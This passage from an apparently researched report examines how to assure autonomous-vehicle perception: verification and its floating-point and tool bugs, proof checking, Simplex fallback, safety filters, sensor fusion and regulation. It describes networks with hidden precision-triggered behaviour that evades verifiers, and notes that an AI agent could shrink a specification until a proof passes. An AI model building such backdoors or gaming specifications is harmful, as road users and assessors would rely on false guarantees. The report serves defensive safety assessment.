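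One response is to distil the large model into a smaller one. Huang and colleagues' student scores 85.19 on a driving benchmark, compared with 85.07 for SimLingo, and takes 34 milliseconds per image instead of 1,544. Without distillation, it scored 34.05. The student uses its language component only after driving, to explain recorded moments, so a verifier could ignore that component. However, Huang and colleagues designed the student for speed and did not try to verify it. It still uses a transformer to process images, and distillation from an ordinary teacher does not make a network robust.

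Computing power is not yet the main obstacle for small systems. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the colour version of the braking problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. That is five months on one GPU but under four hours on a thousand, since each cell can run separately. The manufacturer would have to repeat the work whenever it retrained the network. Nobody knows how long verification would take for a network with half a billion parameters, because the problem is NP-complete and the time can grow much faster than the network.

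### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the car computes with rounded ones. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the same sum gives 1. Graphics processors and software libraries order additions for speed, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

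In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error can break a certificate. They took 64 images of digits and everyday objects that a complete verifier had certified, and dimmed each one until the certificate only just held. Using five ways of computing the same network, they then searched for changes to each image that the certificate covered but that made the network misclassify it. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method. The fastest method, which also rounds most heavily, accounted for 32 of the 82.

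Jia and Rinard chose the dimmed images to be borderline, so 82 in 320 is not the failure rate of ordinary certificates. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images. In Jia and Rinard's tests, CROWN's loose bounds left a margin that offered some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the dimmed versions, but it wrongly certified a network whose weights they had chosen to exploit rounding.

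A malicious supplier could do far more damage by building a network with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes several such networks. One was 98.11% accurate on handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one. Eight verifiers, tested in ten configurations, all missed the behaviour triggered by precision and the hardest version of the behaviour triggered by the order of additions. That version never activated in any of the eight computing environments tested, so it shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantee more than a working attack.

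A carmaker that buys a network or downloads its weights has reason to worry about this. In a network it trained itself, rounding should matter mainly near the boundary between two answers. Requiring a larger margin there is sensible, but Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing. The margin has to exceed a proven bound on the rounding error of the actual software. Networks that use only whole numbers would avoid the problem, but they can be hard to verify. The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition come close to this design, with nearly all their parameters set to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

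Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of every operation, and having the verifier follow the same steps. This should be easier in a car than in a data centre, because the manufacturer chooses the chip and the software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also address the arithmetic that computers actually perform.

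### Faults in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs that contain bugs. In the 2023 competition, the team behind the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers had not exposed the error.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to give a wrong answer by a small margin at chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere. They then discarded every counterexample that a strong attack could find, which left 206 in 26 networks. The tests exposed bugs in the verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the usual winner of the competition. They also show the risk of relying on attacks alone, since an ordinary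 search would have passed all 206 cases as safe.

In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 955 incorrect results for a new tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding agent. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. But when the right answer is unknown, the organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules that prevent this.

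### Proofs that a second program can check

Proving that a fast verifier has no bugs is usually impractical, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). A verifier can instead produce a proof for a much simpler program to check. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verification shows how this works. In the branch where x ≥ 0, its output is y = 0.5x, and suppose the verifier reports that y stays above −0.1. A counterexample would have to satisfy

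−x ≤ 0 and 0.5x ≤ −0.1.

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.5 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The multipliers, 0.5 and 1, are the proof for this branch. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints like these has no solution. The checker only has to multiply and add, however long the verifier took to find them.

A full proof needs multipliers for every branch, so it can become extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average and adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that producing proofs also means switching off some of the verifier's shortcuts. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

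The checker must itself be reliable. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including Farkas' lemma. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified part of a verification tool called VERAPAK. They proved that its central engine, which divides up the input set, always finishes and is structurally correct, but their proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that search for proofs and counterexamples. Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it receives, so if that statement describes a network that uses exact arithmetic, the rounding problem remains.

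### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using proofs for AI systems in general. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

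Andrew Dickson objected later that year, in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs concern symbols and that the physical world has no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to collect. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

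Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this objection in their proposal. They say that the world model need not be complete and that its detail should depend on the specification and the setting. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can occur. In emergency braking, for example, a proof needs only a lower limit on how quickly the car can slow down, not a full theory of tyres. But if the limit has to cover ice, at perhaps 2 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop, and drivers would not accept a car that always kept that distance.

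Dickson's point about symbols applies equally to bridges, which engineers design with simplified models and safety margins. But engineers have had a long time to measure the errors in those models, and the weather isn't chosen to exploit the remaining errors, as an attacker's inputs are. The proposal therefore looks strongest for questions such as braking distance, which depends on a few measurable quantities. Dickson's objection is strongest for camera images, because nobody can reliably bound what the network might see.

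### What AI-written proofs change

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. People can trust the result without reading the whole proof, but they need to trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

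The same approach could remove much of the doubt about faulty verifiers. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for describing neural networks in Lean, uses a small program to check the bounds that outside verifiers produce, rather than trusting them. In February 2026, its developers were still rebuilding α,β-CROWN's search methods in Lean. AI agents could help, since they now do well at large jobs with precise goals. They could also help prove limits on rounding errors for a particular chip, since floating-point arithmetic follows exact rules.

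Reducing the computation needed for a proof does not help when the property is false, as it was in most of the traffic-sign instances. The developer would then have to build a more robust network or accept a smaller disturbance set.

Deciding what to prove is also much harder for driving than for the Riemann hypothesis, which has had a precise statement since 1859. There is no agreed statement of what a camera may see, how other drivers may behave or how much risk is acceptable. AI agents can help by proposing disturbance sets and looking for scenes in which a car meets its specification and still crashes. But checking whether a real camera stays within a proposed set requires measurement, and people have to decide which risks to accept.

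Making proofs easier to produce could even make weak specifications more common. Almost any network that classifies an image correctly will pass if the set around that image is small enough, and an agent could keep shrinking the set until a proof succeeds. If a specification allows the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre, an assessor can see that it is too weak without checking the proof.

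## Combining defences, fallback control and the safety case

A monitor protects people only if the car responds to its alarm. Usually the car gives control to a simpler program that slows or stops it, an arrangement called Simplex. This allows the car to use a learned controller that nobody can verify, but only if the fallback takes over in time and has correct information about the road.

### How Simplex works

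Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a high-performance controller normally runs the vehicle while a safety monitor tracks the vehicle's state. If the monitor determines from a switching rule that danger is near, a fallback controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to match the learned controller's abilities, so it can be simple enough to verify.

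The rule must switch while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a car at speed v is a distance d from a stationary obstacle, and the fallback can brake at a rate b. The learned controller may keep control for one more interval only if

d − x ≥ v′² / (2b),

where x is the furthest the car could travel in that interval and v′ is the highest speed it could reach. Take a speed of 20 metres per second, an interval of 0.05 seconds and braking of 7.93 metres per second squared, the maximum in Akinwande and colleagues' braking problem. If the learned controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car might travel 1 metre, reach 20.15 metres per second and then need 25.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 26.6 metres. On a wet road where b is only 4, it must switch at about 52 metres.

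For systems with more complicated motion, Nesti and colleagues list other ways to set the rule. Engineers can estimate the set of states from which the fallback always recovers, or compute which states the vehicle could reach next. If neither is practical, they can set simple limits on speed and distance from obstacles, as the team did for a small rover. The rule for returning control also needs a margin, such as 40 metres, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly and make the vehicle unstable.

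The team also ran the learned controller and the safety software in isolated parts of one chip, so an attacker who takes over the controller's part can't directly disable the fallback. This isolation helps against malicious software but not against a misleading sign, which reaches the car through a working camera.

### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects individual commands instead of replacing the controller. It needs a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive when the vehicle has room to spare. In the braking example, h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain after a full stop. From all possible commands, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's choice that satisfies

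h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state),

with γ between 0 and 1. The margin can then shrink only by a fraction γ at each step and never falls below zero. Engineers call such an h a control barrier function.

With γ = 0.1 and the same car 30 metres from the obstacle, the margin h is 4.8 metres. If the learned controller does not brake, the margin falls by 1 metre in 0.05 seconds, but the filter allows a fall of only 0.48 metres. The filter therefore brakes at about 4.2 metres per second squared, roughly half of full braking. At 60 metres, it would not change the controller's command.

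This example is unusually easy. Lin and colleagues note that for general systems it is hard to construct a suitable function and to ensure that an acceptable command always exists.

### When the car has the obstacle in the wrong place

Both calculations use d, which comes from perception. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a driver-assistance system, the strongest attack made vehicles within 20 metres appear 34 metres further away on average. With that error, a stopped vehicle 20 metres ahead would appear to be 54 metres away. A car approaching it at 20 metres per second could not avoid a crash even with full braking, but neither the switching rule nor the filter would act. If perception misses the vehicle entirely, neither calculation can be done.

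One remedy is to assume that every estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. To allow for an error of 34 metres, the monitor would have to switch when the obstacle appeared to be 61 metres away, and that covers only the average error under this attack. Lin and colleagues describe barrier functions that take this approach, keeping the vehicle safe in every state consistent with the estimate, but such a function may not exist when the possible error is too large.

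Their own method shows how much error a given controller can tolerate. For an aircraft taxiing in a simulator, they proved that it would stay on the runway for 20 seconds under error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. At 99.7% the proof failed, but other controller settings were safe. They also studied a rover whose position estimate drifts in the dark, by up to 0.1 metres a second in each direction, until it turns on its headlights. They computed how long it could safely drive without light from each position, then had it switch on the lights only when necessary. A car could similarly slow down when its uncertainty grew too large. But the aircraft's limits came from ordinary images and the rover's from an assumed rate of drift, so neither covers errors that an attacker causes.

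A fallback can also fail if it relies on the same corrupted image. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *WIP*, simulated a patch on the road that misled OpenPilot's lane-keeping system. The network's confidence in the lane lines dropped before the car began to drift, and this drop could have triggered an alarm. OpenPilot already responded to low confidence by relying less on the lane lines and more on a path predicted by the same network. That path was also wrong, and the car drifted more than a metre.

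*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by giving the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which uses LiDAR and no machine learning. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This determines how far ahead the car can reliably detect an obstacle of a given height, and therefore the highest speed from which it can stop in time. A printed pattern that fools the camera does not affect this calculation. However, the guarantee assumes that the LiDAR data is correct and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover fake laser echoes or a pedestrian stepping into the road.

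### The cost of stopping

Perception Simplex responds to a missed obstacle by stopping the car. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a less drastic response in a simulator. They replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the learned driver behaved as if it had missed a parked obstacle. Each entry in the table covers ten runs.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
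|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The newer design uses the learned network's lane detection to check whether an obstacle is in the car's path. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car releases the throttle instead of braking. With either safety design, the car never finished a route that had an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could choose a new path, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

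Using the learned lane detection gives an attacker a new opportunity. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the probability of a system failure is f₁ in the older design and

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

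in the newer one. If a lane error always misleads the safety layer, f₃ is 1, and the result is the same as with no safety layer at all. Bansal and colleagues place this case outside their guarantee. They treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor data, so one attack might corrupt both.

An attacker may also want the car to stop. If the car brakes fully at every alarm, anyone who can trigger the monitor can stop it at will. Such a car would be dangerous even without an attacker, because a low false-alarm rate per frame can still mean dozens of false alarms an hour. Suppose it brakes fully from 20 metres per second. A driver 20 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, covers 30 metres before braking and hits the car if both brake equally hard. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared would give that driver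 time to react, but the car would need 100 metres to stop, which is too far if there is a real obstacle close ahead. A sensible compromise is to slow gently after an alarm about the image and brake hard only when a separate sensor confirms an obstacle.

### Do several weak defences make a strong one?

Deng and colleagues recommended combining defences after finding that each one missed some attacks on steering networks. Three monitors that each miss 10% of attacks independently would together miss only 0.1% of randomly chosen attacks, but an attacker searches for an input that all three miss and needs to find only one.

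In 2017, He and colleagues ran this search against several combinations, including one designed so that its parts would cover each other's weaknesses. It used a general classifier of handwritten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The idea was that no image could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. The team attacked it by minimising the sum of all these networks' losses. The attack succeeded on every image, but the changes had to be 81% larger than for a single network.

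Their tests of three detectors also show that a combination may depend mostly on its strongest detector. The third detector added little, because images built to evade either of the other two also evaded it in at least 92% of cases. Images built to evade the third evaded the other two in only 21% and 18% of cases.

*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the data, and combines their answers. It accepts that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attack but argues that a larger and more varied set can compensate for individual weaknesses. That is plausible when attackers don't know about the ensemble. When they do, variety helps only if it makes a shared weakness harder to find, and He and colleagues found shared weaknesses even among specialist classifiers.

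Combining defences helps most when an attacker cannot evade them all at once. PercepGuard, a motion monitor by Man and colleagues, became this kind of defence once it also used the car's own speed, which a printed patch cannot change. A second network that reads the same image usually adds much less protection, because the attacker can alter the image to fool both networks.

### Sensor fusion

Combining a camera with LiDAR or radar looks like a layer of this kind, since a printed pattern does not change how long a laser pulse takes to return. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If the car accepts an object only when both sensors detect it, an attacker must fool both to create a false object but only one to hide a real object. If either sensor is enough, the reverse is true. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker must fool two to do either.

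Some tasks, however, depend on a single sensor. LiDAR can't confirm the number on a speed-limit sign, so fusion gives little protection against the false signs that Ma and colleagues showed to production cars. A map of known signs could provide a second source, but it would lack temporary ones. A second identical camera would capture the same sticker as the first, and Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) warn in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that adding more sensors of one type does not stop an attack designed for that type.

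Khan and colleagues found only seven studies of attacks on sensor fusion among the 48 in their April 2026 survey, and most of those involved manipulating a single sensor. They argue that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they are trying to stop. They simulated a coordinated attack by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and adding matching points at the same location in the LiDAR scan. The perception model reported the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

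This is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and colleagues show one scene, and they edited the data instead of attacking physical sensors. They call PointPillars a fusion model, but its standard version uses only LiDAR points. If they used that version, the pasted image had no effect, and the result shows only that fake points can fool a LiDAR detector. A real attack would also have to synchronise the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels a metre in 50 milliseconds, enough to separate the two false pedestrians. Fusion probably makes false objects harder to create, but nobody yet knows by how much.

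### What regulations and standards require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity rules for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect it against them, and detect and respond to attacks. They must also carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. The approval authority then has a vehicle of that type tested, with a focus on the highest risks.

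These testing provisions set no detection rate and do not mention adaptive attacks. However, manufacturers must keep assessing whether their defences still work as new threats appear, including after the cars are sold. So if researchers published an adaptive attack on a monitor in a production car, the manufacturer would have to consider it. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a misleading poster, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a poster doesn't tamper with any component.

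Several standards cover related ground. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

| Standard | Subject | Relevance to attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | cybersecurity engineering | requires threat and risk analysis but no particular defence |
| ISO 21448 | hazards without a malfunction | covers accidental misreadings, excludes cybersecurity threats |
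| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough |
| UL 4600 | safety cases for autonomous products | lets developers choose their tests but requires them to justify the choice |

The same perception error can be a safety problem or a security problem, depending on its cause. If a network misreads a sign because it is dirty, the error falls under ISO 21448, but if someone altered the sign to cause that error, it is a security problem. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams could easily end up with neither team responsible for altered signs.

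In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The draft relies more on a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

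### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that a printed pattern will not make its car brake hard on a motorway. For a network trained by distillation, the evidence would be its error rate under attacks designed for that network. The 0.45% attack success rate reported for defensive distillation in 2015 would not qualify, because the attack had not been adapted to the defence. For a monitor, the evidence would be its detection rate under adaptive attack and its number of false alarms per hour of driving.

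A certificate from formal verification can support a narrow claim, for example that the steering stays within a tolerance for every image in the disturbance set. The manufacturer must show separately that the set includes the images the camera will receive. Similarly, a proof that the fallback controller can stop the car is useful only with evidence that the controller receives correct distances. A written safety case makes these assumptions easier for an assessor to find and challenge, though it can still omit an attack that nobody has considered.

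An assessor can ask for adaptive tests even where no rule requires them. In Carlini and colleagues' first experiments, an AI agent's attempt to break an image defence cost less than four dollars. Testing printed patterns on a track costs far more, so it makes sense to run the digital attack first and track-test only the defences that withstand it.
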